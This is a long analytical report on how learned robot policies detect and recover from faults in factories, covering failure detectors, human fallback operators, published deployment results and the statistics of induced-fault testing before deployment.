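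The clock does well because successful runs stop as soon as the task is done, while failed ones often continue to the time limit. Many tests, including those in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), count an alarm at any point in a failed run as correct, even if it comes too late to help. When Li and colleagues used a score that rewards early alarms, the clock was never significantly better than FIPER and was clearly worse on two tasks.

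They also measured how much camera images help a detector that already tracks the robot's movements. Across 1,248 simulated episodes, adding images raised the detector's score for telling failures from successes by 0.0035, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. They had set 0.02 as the smallest improvement that would matter in practice. The test covered only two tasks, but it suggests that high published scores may be weak evidence that a detector can warn of failures early.

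A clock is still a cheap safeguard against a robot that has got stuck, though not against one that keeps loading wrong brackets.

### Missed failures and false alarms

*FailureGen* tests detectors on an industrial task in which a two-armed robot picks up a reel of electronic parts, passes it from one arm to the other and adds it to a stack. The test used 41 episodes without a failure and 33 episodes with a total of 36 failures. The failures were missed pickups, slips during pickup and drops during the handover.

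Without training on this task, the underlying model caught 25 of the 36 failures but raised a false alarm in all 41 clean episodes. The developers then trained it on 66 real episodes in two ways, which differed mainly in the ratio of normal moments to failure moments. The model did best when they added 75 artificial video clips of failures to the same real episodes, catching 33 failures with no false alarms. In the three failures it didn't catch, the robot had missed a pickup.

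Whether a detector is worth using depends on how common faults are and what each error costs. Let $\lambda$ be the chance of a fault in one cycle, $m$ the share of faults the detector misses and $f$ the share of normal cycles in which it raises a false alarm. If a missed fault costs $L$ and a needless stop costs $S$, the expected cost per cycle is

$$C=\lambda\,m\,L+(1-\lambda)\,f\,S$$

This leaves out the cost of justified stops, which are rare. The table applies the formula to the detectors in *FailureGen*, using the same invented figures as before: one fault in 2,000 cycles, €20,000 for a bad batch and €50 for a stop.

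| Detector | Failures caught (of 36) | Clean episodes with a false alarm (of 41) | Expected cost per cycle (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| No training on the task | 25 | 41 | 53.0 |
| Real data, equal numbers of normal and failure moments | 21 | 4 | 9.0 |
| Real data, five normal moments per failure moment | 28 | 5 | 8.3 |
| Real data and artificial failures | 33 | 0 | 0.8 |

At these costs, the untrained detector is much worse than having no detector, and the detectors trained only on real data are barely worth having. The last detector looks excellent and raised no false alarms, but 41 clean episodes are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A detector with a false alarm rate of 7 per cent would still have about a one in twenty chance of raising none in 41 episodes. At that rate, the expected cost would be about €4.3 per cycle, and the robot would stop needlessly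 more than 30 times in an eight-hour shift.

The test may also overstate how well the detectors work. The developers corrected labels and excluded some episodes after inspecting false alarms, although they scored every detector on the same final set. One excluded recording showed a reel dropped during transport, which did not fit any of their failure categories. A detector on a production line would need to catch uncategorized faults like this one.

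### Calling a person

Recova requests human help when it runs out of options, and a detector's alarm usually leads to the same request. In one session, one operator looked after four Recova stations for 14 minutes. Human control took up 11 per cent of the stations' combined time, or about six minutes. At that rate, one person could serve at most nine stations, and only if no two needed help at once.

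Calling a person also assumes that the person can still do what the robot cannot. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge questioned this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about operators of automated industrial plants. She argued that designers automate the work they understand and leave operators with whatever is too difficult to automate. Operators then have to take over in the hardest cases without the routine work that once kept them in practice.

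Bainbridge described several ways this weakens the fallback. Manual skills fade with disuse, so a formerly expert operator may now perform like an inexperienced one. People are slower to recall knowledge they seldom use, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by controlling it and seeing the results. They are also poor at watching for rare events, because their attention to a display where little happens declines within about half an hour. Even skilled operators need time to find out what state a process is in, and Bainbridge noted that some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do so.

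However, the number of faults a person handles doesn't necessarily fall. The feeder operator in the earlier example dealt with one kind of jam about 50 times a year. If a robot clears nine in ten of those jams, she deals with five a year at that station. If she looks after ten such stations, she still deals with 50 a year, and they are the difficult ones, so she may stay good at freeing brackets.

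She would no longer do the ordinary loading that taught her what a feeder sounds like when it is working properly, and someone hired after the robots arrived would never have done it. Bainbridge similarly warned that the first automated plants relied on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation could not be expected to have.

Bainbridge argued from research on skill and attention rather than reporting an experiment, and a bracket feeder is simpler than a chemical plant. Her argument still applies to systems that learn from the people who correct their failures. If operators lose their skill, the demonstrations Recova collects when a new failure occurs will get worse too.

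A general model could make up for some of this by describing what has happened at the station and suggesting likely causes. But the operator needs enough experience to doubt the model when it confidently reports that everything is in order, as Opus 5.5 did with the cubes on the lid.

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. For a robot cell, an hour of hand loading each day would also produce new recordings. A simulator cannot reproduce unknown faults, so she recommended teaching operators general problem-solving strategies instead of a fixed response to each fault.

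## What factory deployments have shown

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the faults. Faults on a production line are unplanned, so deployments could show how often robots encounter them and who deals with them. Companies tend to publish hours worked and parts handled instead. Two research teams, at the German industrial group Siemens and the Korean robotics company Neuromeka, have been much more open about their problems.

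### Packing accessory bags

At a Siemens factory in Erlangen, two robot arms packed small transparent bags, each containing a user manual and a connector cable. The robot had to pick one bag from a pile and fit it into the space left in a cardboard package that already held a product. If any of the contents stuck up above the product, the package would not close flat.

*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Siemens team fine-tuned π0.5, the vision-language-action model used in several earlier experiments, for this one job. They developed their method on a laboratory mock-up, where they recorded about 900 episodes. They then had roughly two weeks on the factory floor, where they recorded 2,535 episodes, or about 10 hours, starting with small, tidy piles of bags and finishing with dense, jumbled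 ones.

Between rounds, the team studied how the policy failed and recorded recoveries from those failures, such as missing a grasp, picking up several bags at once or placing a bag badly. These 242 recovery episodes made up nearly 10 per cent of the factory data.

The team write that the final success rates "did not meet expectations". They don't give the rates, but their other figures imply an upper limit for one trial. That trial started with 30 bags, and one type of error occurred in 7.7 per cent of the failed attempts. With so few attempts, only 1 in 13 or 2 in 26 rounds to that figure. So at least 13 attempts must have failed, and the robot packed at most 17 of the 30 bags correctly.

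Across the two trials with jumbled bags, 65 per cent of failed attempts left some of the bag's contents on top of the product. The robot grasped more than one bag in 23 per cent of these failures, did not push the bag fully into the box in 15 per cent, and grasped the bag badly or not at all in 15 per cent. Some attempts included more than one of these errors. The researchers attribute a large share of the failures to the cameras' poor view of the bag.

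All four error types are mistakes in carrying out the task. None covers a fault such as a torn bag or a missing cable. A robot that neatly packed a bag with no cable in it would pass every check the team describes.

People doing this job usually shake the bag to settle its contents and curl it to fit the space, but the team also had to leave out both movements. Shaking is fast and hard to teleoperate consistently, and a policy with no memory cannot keep track of how many times it has shaken the bag. Curling takes more dexterity than the operators could manage through the robot. The team used simpler movements instead. One arm lifts the bag so that gravity settles the contents, while the other pushes in anything that sticks out and presses the bag flat.

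This decision was sensible because it made data collection faster and reduced errors in the episodes. But it also meant that part of the workers' skill was lost before the factory data was recorded. The most common failure was misplaced contents, which shaking helps to prevent. The team did not test whether shaking would have reduced this failure, but it suggests that a policy with memory might learn such movements.

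The Siemens team also has doubts about its recovery data. To record a recovery, an operator first steered the robot into a failed state and then out of it. The team warns that these staged states may differ from the ones the policy gets into by itself, and would prefer to let the policy run and have a person take over. Hu and colleagues had raised the same objection, which the β-Data results partly addressed. The Siemens team did not train a version without the recovery episodes, so its disappointing result doesn't show whether those episodes helped.

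### A five-hour soldering run

Neuromeka's robot did much better at a job that looks harder. At the company's factory in Pohang, it picked up the core of an electric motor, inserted three flexible cables into holes in a circuit board and soldered them in place. The gap between cable and hole is 0.3 to 0.6 millimetres. The robot made 108 motors in 5 hours 10 minutes, and 322 of the 324 cable operations succeeded, according to *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026).

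The robot had learned only parts of the job. A conventional program set the order of the steps and replayed fixed movements wherever the parts were always in the same place. Learned controllers handled grasping the motor, inserting the cables and guiding the soldering iron. Each controller needed less than 20 minutes of data. Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned π0.5 on a similar amount of data, and it inserted cables less reliably than either their own controller or a conventional vision program.

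That comparison gives a large model very little data to learn from, but a broader assessment also found such models poorly prepared for factories. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) assessed 324 robot models against 149 criteria for industrial use, and even the best model met only a fraction of them. They relied partly on a language model to apply the criteria and checked its judgments against experts'.

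Both failures in Pohang happened the same way. The tip of the cable caught on the edge of the hole, and as the robot kept pushing, the cable bent and then snapped into place, making the cable and the gripper vibrate. For a moment the cable was fully inserted, so the software registered a success and ended the step. The cable then settled partway out of the hole and came loose during later handling.

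The robot did not detect either slip. An operator found both during routine checks and repaired each in about 47 seconds. The 99.4 per cent success rate is for single operations. Both bad joints were on a black cable, so they were probably in different motors. If so, 106 of 108 motors, or about 98 per cent, came off the robot without a defect.

Experienced workers took 141 seconds per motor on average, compared with 159 for the robot. The workers' times varied more, partly because they sometimes stopped to correct an insertion or soldering error. The robot's times do not include such corrections, which someone else made later.

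Production also stopped three times for reasons unrelated to the robot's movements. The solder feeder jammed once and needed maintenance, and twice the operator forgot to load cables into the holder. The robot could not check whether the cables were there. Kim and colleagues report these stops but exclude them from the 5 hours 10 minutes.

### Eight anomalies and their remedies

After the run, the researchers added a monitor for eight kinds of anomaly, some that had occurred in the factory and others they considered plausible. They tested it by creating each anomaly on purpose. The paper gives the frequency of each during the run as a percentage, and the table lists the equivalent count out of 324 operations.

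| Anomaly | Times in the run | How the monitor detects it | Response | Detection rate in induced tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor of the wrong size | 0 | Size of its outline in the image | Stop, and a person removes it | 100 |
| Foreign object or badly placed motor | 0 | A general AI model compares the scene with a normal image | Stop, and a person corrects it | 98.3 |
| Missing or wrong cable | 2 | Comparison with images of correctly loaded cables | Stop, and a person replaces it | 96.7 |
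| Light off or camera blocked | 0 | Brightness of the image | Stop, and a person checks | 100 |
| Insertion ended too early | 2 | Success signal must last half a second | Robot continues inserting | 100 |
| Cable will not go in | 3 | Time limit | Robot discards it and tries another | 100 |
| Failed solder joint | 0 | Robot releases the clamp and checks whether the cable drops | Stop, and a person inspects and repairs | 78 |
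| Solder feeder fault | 1 | Error signal from the feeder | Stop, and a person repairs it | 100 |

Four of the eight kinds never occurred during the run. The other four accounted for eight incidents, or roughly one every 40 minutes. The robot handled three of these incidents itself by throwing away a cable that would not go in and taking another, and people handled the other five.

The robot succeeded in those three cases because engineers had written a rule for when to abandon a cable, not because it had watched a worker. Engineers also wrote the other responses in the table, which they could add without retraining because the responses are separate from the learned controllers. The controllers did learn from some corrective demonstrations, which began where an early version had failed. These demonstrations lasted less than a minute in total and covered unfamiliar motor positions and cases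 where the software had failed to recognise that a step was complete.

The team also had to add a force sensor because, in the camera images, a cable stuck at the edge of a hole looked much like one that had gone in. They put the sensor under the motor and programmed the robot to pull back a few millimetres and retry whenever the force rose too high. A worker would probably feel the difference through her fingers, and the sensor was a fairly easy substitute for that sense of touch.

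For foreign objects, the engineers gave the general AI model, Kimi-K2.5, written instructions to count upside-down motors and motors that already have cables as wrong, and to ignore glare on the circuit board and motors cut off by the edge of the picture. An interview with an operator could supply this kind of knowledge.

The detection rates look good, but each comes from 60 trials that included both normal and faulty conditions (98.3 per cent is 59 of 60). They seem to measure how often the monitor was right overall, so they don't show how often it would stop a healthy line. The monitor was clearly weaker on failed solder joints, at 78 per cent, and Kim and colleagues say people still need to inspect the motors, both for bad joints and for problems nobody foresaw.

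Engineers can often build a detector and a safe response for a known fault without recording any demonstrations. But someone has to identify the fault first, and nobody had planned for the missing cables before production started.

### Output figures without fault counts

Dividing running time by the number of times a person had to step in would be a useful way to compare deployments. *Habilis-β* (2026) proposes reporting this mean time between interventions along with tasks completed per hour, both measured in continuous runs. The result depends on what counts as an intervention. In Pohang, counting only the three stops gives a mean of 103 minutes, while including the two repaired joints lowers it to 62 minutes.

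In the best-known humanoid deployment, the American company Figure AI put its Figure 02 robot to work in 2025 at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where it took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a fixture for welding. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* gives totals of more than 1,250 hours and 90,000 parts. It also names three measures of progress: cycle time, placement accuracy and the number of times a person had to pause or reset the robot, with a target of zero per shift. The company mentions logging these interventions but does not publish how many there were, so their rate cannot be calculated.

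Figure AI's published totals include about 550 hours beyond what the loading work required. The robot loaded three parts per cycle, so 90,000 parts took about 30,000 cycles, or 700 hours at the required 84 seconds each. Figure AI does not explain the remaining time, which might include waiting for the line, slow early cycles, testing or stops for faults.

The company wanted placement accuracy, the share of cycles in which all three parts were loaded correctly, to be above 99 per cent. A ten-hour shift has room for about 430 cycles, so up to four could go wrong without missing the target. A person or a machine has to deal with any badly placed panel before the welding robots reach it.

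The only fault that Figure AI describes in detail was in the robot's hardware, so training on workers' demonstrations would not have fixed it. The forearm failed more often than any other hardware part. For the next model, Figure 03, engineers redesigned the wrist electronics and removed a circuit board and some moving cables.

BMW's account also contains little about faults. Torka, in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, calls the deployment successful and announces a new task, in which Figure 03 will sort parts into a trolley in the order that assembly workers need them. The press release also describes a separate quality system at Spartanburg that inspects work by camera and sound. With that system in place, the robots may not need to detect defects by sound.

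The electronics and car maker Xiaomi has released figures from its own factory several times in 2026. In March, two humanoid robots completed about 90 per cent of their tasks in a three-hour trial, according to TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* (2026). TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026) reports that by July the success rate at loading self-tapping nuts had risen from 90.2 to 98 per cent, one percentage point below human workers. Two newer tasks, sorting side panels for the centre console and folding parts bins, had a success rate of 90 per cent.

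A robot with a 98 per cent success rate fails twice as often as a worker with a 99 per cent rate. Parolari (2026), in *Xiaomi ha convertido su fábrica de coches eléctricos en una escuela* ("Xiaomi has turned its electric-car factory into a school"), mentions cycles of 76 seconds. At that pace, the worker would have about four failures in an eight-hour shift and the robot about eight. Parolari also points out that the 98 per cent applies to one task and that people still had to intervene.

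In November 2026 Xiaomi announced that a robot had worked a full eight-hour shift at the side-panel station for the first time. Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026) reports that the robot met the day's production requirements and corrected errors on its own. That is impressive for a station where one attempt in ten had failed four months earlier. But Xiaomi gave no count of errors, corrections or human interventions, so the errors may have been ordinary slips such as a dropped panel. eWeek's *Xiaomi Puts Humanoid Robots on a Factory Clock* had criticized an earlier update for omitting how often operators stepped in and how the robot behaved when a part was misaligned.

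In a release carried by the news agency AAP in April 2026, another Chinese company, AGIBOT, reported over 140 hours of operation on a production line, with a success rate above 99.9 per cent and a downtime loss below 4 per cent. If that loss is a share of the 140 hours, the line could have been down for up to about five and a half hours. A breakdown of the causes would be more informative about faults than the success rate, but the company says only that the robot needed "minimal human intervention".

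AGIBOT's deployment outside the factory was more revealing. TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026) reports that six of the company's robots worked in a Shanghai shop on 2 and 3 November, and that two did not perform well enough to be kept on. Neely (2026), a consultant, adds in the blog post *Automation exception logs (robotics)* that one of the two left the shop after meeting a full rubbish bin it could not get around, and the other could not stock shelves. These failures give a buyer a better idea of the robots' limits than the 1,730 tasks they completed, although a full bin is not a rare event and a shop is less controlled than a production line. Neely advises buyers to ask for a log of how often a robot stops, what it does then and who notices.

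### Remote operators

Some companies include human help in the service they sell. Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts from two customers that use its models commercially. One, Weave, folds laundry for businesses in the San Francisco area, and remote specialists step in when the robot cannot produce a presentable fold. Including Weave's data in the model's pretraining halved interventions per load and cut repeated missed grasps by 42 per cent.

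The other, Ultra, packs orders in warehouses across the United States. It reports a full shift at 96.4 per cent autonomy, with a remote team handling the rest. If that percentage refers to time, as Weave's does, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. By the calculation used for Recova, one person could then serve up to 27 robots instead of nine.

A share of time is still an incomplete measure. Seventeen minutes could be a hundred ten-second nudges, which would suggest that the policy makes many small mistakes, or one long struggle with a jammed packing machine, which would suggest that it had encountered a problem it could not handle at all.

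These customers offer some evidence that policies get better at recovery. Ultra says that the newer model, π0.6, uses a wider range of strategies when something unusual happens and sticks to them more firmly, but it gives no examples or counts. Its remote team also records new training data whenever it steps in, so later training can cover problems that were once unusual. If a label printer runs out of paper, though, a remote operator will probably have to phone somebody in the warehouse.

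Engineers are already designing factories on the assumption that people will handle the exceptions. *ROSA* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for running AI models for whole fleets of robots. The paper describes a "robot factory" where robots do known production tasks under human supervision. For each task, the factory's engineers specify how the robot should respond to a failure or a safety warning, such as by stopping, returning to a safe position, trying again or calling a person.

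### Cheap faults and costly ones

These deployments are consistent with the optimistic view that faults are rare enough for people to handle without losing much production time. The run in Pohang is the best evidence for it. Kim and colleagues estimate that human corrections added about 0.5 per cent to production time, but that counts only the two repaired joints. Adding their measured recovery times for the jammed feeder and the missing cables brings the total to about eight minutes, still less than 3 per cent of the run.

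The same operator now loads parts every 12 to 15 minutes and also tests finished motors in between. The researchers estimate that this cuts the time for that stage of production from 319 seconds per motor to between 160 and 176. A gain of that size can make up for the time lost to many jammed feeders. BMW's decision to start a second project and Ultra's plan to expand to hundreds of deployments also suggest that faults have not made the robots too expensive to use. However, both companies may have begun with the easiest stations.

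Short runs mostly show cheap faults. At the €50 per stop assumed earlier, the five problems that people handled in Pohang would have cost €250, or 77 cents for each of the 324 operations. Undetected bad batches in the feeder example cost far more, an average of €10 per cycle, but a run of 324 operations would probably not include one. We can therefore learn very little about the most expensive faults from the low costs in Pohang.

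Run length is less of a problem at Spartanburg. In about 30,000 cycles, a fault that occurs once in 2,000 cycles would come up around 15 times. If such faults affected the BMW line, Figure AI has probably recorded some of them, along with how people responded, but the company has not published its records.

People can also correct only the faults that someone notices. At Neuromeka, an operator checked the finished motors. The factory's routine tests include hanging a 2.5-kilogram weight from the soldered cables for a minute and measuring the resistance between them, so a bad joint was unlikely to pass. A wrong bracket at the press might pass every routine check and fail months later, after reaching a customer, so it would not be included in a count of interventions.

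The optimistic view is probably right about faults that stop the line or show up in inspection, at least where an experienced person is nearby. There is much less reason to believe it about faults that leave the robot working normally. Deployments provide little evidence that robots learn from demonstrations how to handle faults. The clearest successes came from rules that engineers wrote, and people handled most of the remaining problems.

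That arrangement may become harder to maintain, because Bainbridge's warning about skills fading without practice applies directly here. Before the robot arrived in Pohang, a worker soldered all three joints on every motor. During the run, people repaired two joints out of 324.

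## How to test for missing competence before deployment

A supplier might demonstrate its robot by having it load 50 brackets into a press while the buyer watches. If every bracket goes in correctly, the buyer has good evidence that the robot can load brackets, but almost none that it can handle a wrong bracket jamming the feeder, which happens once in 2,000 cycles. A robot that could not handle that fault would still have a 97.5 per cent chance of finishing the demonstration without encountering it.

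In an induced-fault test, testers create a fault instead of waiting for one to occur, then record how the robot responds. For instance, they might hide a wrong bracket in the feeder. Neuromeka's researchers tested their anomaly monitor this way. Planning such a test takes some statistics, because a run of successes is usually weaker evidence than people expect.

### What a clean record can show

Let $p$ be the chance that the robot fails any one trial, and assume that trials are independent. The chance of $n$ trials without a failure is then $(1-p)^n$. By convention, testers rule out any value of $p$ that would make such a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value left satisfies $(1-p)^n=0.05$, which gives

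$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The table shows how often failures could still occur after failure-free runs of different lengths, at a station with 480 one-minute cycles in a shift.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (%) | Failures per shift at that rate |
|---|---|---|
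| 10 | 25.9 | 124 |
| 20 | 13.9 | 67 |
| 50 | 5.8 | 28 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 14 |
| 300 | 1.0 | 5 |

A robot that handles all 50 brackets correctly in a demonstration could therefore still fail 28 times a shift. It may well fail much less often, but 50 brackets are too few to establish that.

A more general formula, the Clopper–Pearson bound, also covers records that include failures. One failure in 50 trials raises the limit from 5.8 to 9.1 per cent. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound to help a client accept or reject a policy that arrives as a sealed program. The client chooses the highest failure rate it can tolerate and accepts the policy only if the bound is lower. To show a failure rate under 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the policy needs 59 passes in a row.

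The method counts an episode as a failure if the policy misses its goal or breaks a safety limit. If only safety counted, a policy could get a perfect record by ending every episode immediately. The client defines the goal, so in a trial with a cracked housing, the goal could be to stop and call someone.

Published tests rarely include enough trials to support strong claims. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on learned control of robot hands. Of the 89 that reported an experiment on a real robot, 19 did not report the number of trials. Among those that reported a number for each task or condition, the most common was ten. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual range for robot manipulation tests at 10 to 60 trials.

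These limits also assume that trials are independent, which trials on one setup usually aren't. Fifty brackets may come from the same box and pass through a feeder that someone adjusted that morning. If the 50 trials used five boxes and the outcome depended entirely on the box, the tester would have only five independent results, and the failure rate could plausibly be as high as 45 per cent. Most real tests fall between these extremes. Spreading trials over several boxes, days and shifts helps, as does reporting how many of each the test included.

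### Frequency and mishandling

A fault causes trouble only if it occurs and the robot then mishandles it. With $p_i$ as the chance that fault $i$ occurs in one cycle and $c_i$ as the chance that the robot handles it correctly, the rate of mishandled faults per cycle is

$$R=\sum_i p_i\,(1-c_i)$$

provided that two faults almost never strike in the same cycle. Ordinary running measures only the total, and slowly. It is much quicker to estimate each $p_i$ from the factory's records and each $c_i$ from induced tests.

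If a fault occurs once in 2,000 one-minute cycles, testers would have to wait about 60,000 cycles, or 1,000 hours, for 30 natural cases. If they need 15 minutes to set up, run and clear each induced trial, they can complete 30 trials in seven and a half hours. For a fault ten times rarer, they would wait about 10,000 hours for the natural cases, but the induced trials would still take seven and a half hours.

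If the robot passes all 30 tests, it could still mishandle up to 9.5 per cent of these faults. Multiplying that rate by the fault's frequency gives at most one mishandled case in about 21,000 cycles, or 44 shifts. The robot would need to run for about 63,000 ordinary cycles without mishandling this fault to show the same thing.

Whether 9.5 per cent is good enough depends on the harm. At the €20,000 assumed earlier for a bad batch, a robot that misses every wrong bracket costs an average of €10 per cycle. If the robot passes all thirty tests, the highest plausible cost falls to 95 cents per cycle. For a fault that could injure someone, mishandling even 1 per cent of cases may be far too much, and it takes about 300 passes to show that the rate is lower than that.

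The more kinds of fault testers check, the more likely it is that at least one limit will be wrong. With 20 kinds and a separate 95 per cent limit for each, that chance can be 64 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of all 20 limits at once, testers can run 60 trials per fault instead of 30. At 15 minutes a trial, that takes 300 hours in total, so testers have good reason to decide which faults matter most.

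The failure frequencies are less certain than they look in the calculation, because maintenance logs have gaps and some rates may rise once the operator has gone. If she used to straighten crooked brackets before they could jam the feeder, a robot that doesn't will face more jams than the factory recorded while she worked there.

### Running the test

A manufacturer could organise the work as follows:

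1. List the faults, using maintenance logs, interviews with operators, and failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers go through a machine part by part and ask how each could fail and with what result.
2. Rank the faults by frequency and harm together.
3. Write down the correct response to each fault, then create the fault repeatedly in varied forms.
4. Mix in normal runs to catch false alarms.
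5. Keep some of the faults secret from the robot's developers.
6. Score noticing, diagnosis, choice of response, action and confirmation separately.
7. Test again after every update to the model.

Ranking failures by frequency alone would give the wrong priorities. A dropped bracket might happen once in 50 cycles and cost ten cents, an average of 0.2 cents per cycle. A wrong bracket is forty times rarer but costs up to €10 per cycle.

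**Creating the fault.** The test should vary the bracket, its position and how badly it blocks the track, because 30 jams with the same bracket wedged at the same angle are close to one trial repeated 30 times. *Residual Fault Adaptation for Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation Under Runtime Joint Faults* (2026) varies faults systematically for a robot hand. Its test covers 288 combinations of six joint fault types, 16 joints and three severity levels. The software adjusts how often each fault type appears during training, but the test keeps its own fixed mix, so the training frequencies can't distort the results.

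Testers also have to check that the fault happened. *EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes this check in a simulated test of two robot policies on six tasks, such as passing a block from one arm to the other. Software introduced eight kinds of fault, including delayed commands to one arm and a gripper that let go too soon. For each run, the researchers confirmed that the fault had taken effect and, separately, that the robot had encountered the situation the fault was supposed to create. Of the 74 possible combinations of task, policy and fault, only 63 produced valid tests. At the feeder, a planted bracket might slip through without jamming or still be in the bowl when the trial ends, and counting those trials as passes would overstate how well the robot handles jams.

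Tian and colleagues paired 1,600 faulty runs with controls in which the intervention changed nothing, to make sure that the fault itself caused what they saw. A tester at the press could do the same by opening the feeder, moving a few brackets and closing it again. If the robot stops after that too, it may be responding to the open lid or the tester's hands rather than the fault.

Planning the tests this way mainly improved their coverage. Faults chosen at random from the same list exposed the robots to a dangerous situation about as often, but the planned tests reached every combination in each repetition of the experiment. That coverage is the main benefit for a manufacturer that already knows which faults it cares about.

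Software can also create some faults on a real robot, such as a frozen camera image or a delayed command. *Alpha* (2026) describes a way to do this in simulation for robots controlled by language models. The method inserts faults into what the robot perceives, how it moves and how its programs exchange data, without changing the controller or the model's instructions. Software is convenient for creating faults in the robot, but testers still have to put a wrong bracket into the feeder by hand.

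A robot can complete its task and still respond badly. In the main comparison by Tian and colleagues, which tested their method 600 times, the robots broke a safety rule but still finished the task in 82 runs. A tester who recorded only task completion would have passed all 82.

A single score for fault handling also loses information. The table gives invented results for two robots, each tested in 30 trials with the wrong brackets in the feeder.

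| Step | Robot A (of 30) | Robot B (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed a problem before the next press stroke | 6 | 29 |
| Reported that the bracket was wrong | 6 | 12 |
| Chose to stop and hold parts back | 5 | 27 |
| Stopped with the press and arm in a safe position | 5 | 27 |
| Checked for and held back every affected part | 5 | 4 |

The robots have almost the same number of complete successes, five and four, but need quite different repairs. Robot A probably needs a microphone or a better camera. Robot B detects nearly every problem and stops, often without identifying the cause, but it can't determine which parts to hold back. Linking it to a record of when someone opened each box might fix that. If a person can work out which parts to check, Robot B is much safer to install than Robot A.

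Some policies output only movements, so testers cannot directly score how well they diagnose a fault. Testers can still compare how a policy responds to faults that look alike but need different fixes, such as a wrong bracket and a dry track.

Drawing on an earlier guide to robot evaluation, Abuelsamen recommends that testers write the criteria before the run, have someone else do the scoring, and alternate between policies without telling the scorer which one is running. These precautions matter more for faults than for simple grasping, because people can easily disagree afterwards about whether the robot was right to stop.

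Fifty normal cycles without a false alarm are still consistent with up to 28 needless stops per shift. It takes about 1,440 cycles without a false alarm, or 24 hours, to show that the robot stops needlessly less than once a shift. Normal cycles need no setup, though, and they produce usable parts, so a sensible plan might scatter a few dozen trials of each important fault through three full shifts of ordinary work. The operator shouldn't announce the trials, and they should come at irregular intervals, since a robot with a long memory could in principle learn to expect a fault every half hour.

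If developers know all the faults in the test, they can write a rule for each. That is good engineering for those faults, but it makes the test useless for predicting how the robot will handle others. Keeping a random selection of the faults secret preserves some evidence of how the robot will handle faults it has no specific rule for.

The number of different faults then matters more than the number of trials with each. Abuelsamen makes the same point about objects a robot has not seen before, where a claim accurate to within ten percentage points requires about 93 objects, however often the robot handles each one. A factory could more realistically test ten secret faults. A robot that handles all ten correctly might still mishandle up to 26 per cent of the faults on the list the testers drew them from. Once developers see the results, those faults are no longer secret, so the testers need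 a supply of new ones.

Gao and colleagues treat every new set of model weights as a candidate that must be validated before release. An update that improves grasping might weaken a stopping behavior that nobody thought to test, particularly if the new training data consists of completed tasks.

Repeating 300 hours of tests for each update is hardly practical. Snyder and colleagues offer a way to end a comparison early without inflating the chance of a false conclusion. They designed it to show that a new policy is better, but it can equally show that an update has made things worse. The old and new versions face the same sequence of conditions, and each trial gets a score from 0 to 1, such as the share of the five steps that the robot completed. The tester keeps a running total that starts at 1 and changes after each pair of trials:

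$$E_n=E_{n-1}\,\bigl[1+\xi_n\,(r_n^{\text{old}}-r_n^{\text{new}})\bigr]$$

Here $r_n$ is a version's score in trial $n$, and $\xi_n$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the method sets using only earlier results. If the update is no worse on average, the total has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore check the total after every trial and reject the update as soon as it reaches 20. If the old version always scored 0.4 higher and $\xi_n$ stayed at 0.5, the total would reach 20 after 17 pairs.

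On existing robot data, their method needed up to 70 per cent fewer trials than tests with a fixed number. Much of this reduction comes from grading performance instead of recording only pass or fail. Abuelsamen cites a comparison that took 80 trials with pass or fail and 18 with graded scores. However, an update may still be harmful even if the total never reaches 20, so faults with serious consequences still need a full set of trials.

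Robots that learn while working are harder to test. The system by Gu and colleagues described earlier produces a new version after every five saved episodes, which leaves no time to test each one. A factory could let a copy of the policy learn in the background and release that copy only after it passes the tests.

### Searching for failures in simulation

Physical tests cover only the conditions that someone chose to try. A simulator can try thousands more overnight and concentrate on those where the robot begins to fail. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) describes this kind of test for robots that pick up an object and place it elsewhere. The test varies eight conditions, including the object's weight, size and shape, its surface friction and the number of obstacles.

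In the first stage, the software runs 10,000 trials with each of two robot arms, spread evenly over the whole range of conditions. In the second, it finds the values of each condition at which the robot succeeds between 30 and 70 per cent of the time, and runs another 10,000 trials there with one of the arms. It focuses on these values because trials add little information where the robot nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. All 30,000 trials took less than 14 hours on one computer.

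The result is a map of where the robot can work. For one arm, Kim fitted a formula for the friction $\mu^*$ at which the robot succeeds half the time with an object of mass $m$ in kilograms:

$$\mu^*(m)=\frac{1.469+0.419\,m}{3.691-1.400\,m}$$

A 100-gram object needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.43, and heavier objects need more. The formula gives 0.82 for a one-kilogram object, but the paper's text gives 0.62, so engineers should recalculate such limits before relying on them.

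The search found weaknesses that a fixed set of tests missed. A scripted controller, which follows written instructions instead of a learned policy, passed all 68 of Kim's standard test scenes. In the even search with the same type of arm, scripted control succeeded only 33 per cent of the time. Many of the conditions in the search may never occur in a particular factory, but a buyer who saw only the perfect score would not have known which ones to check.

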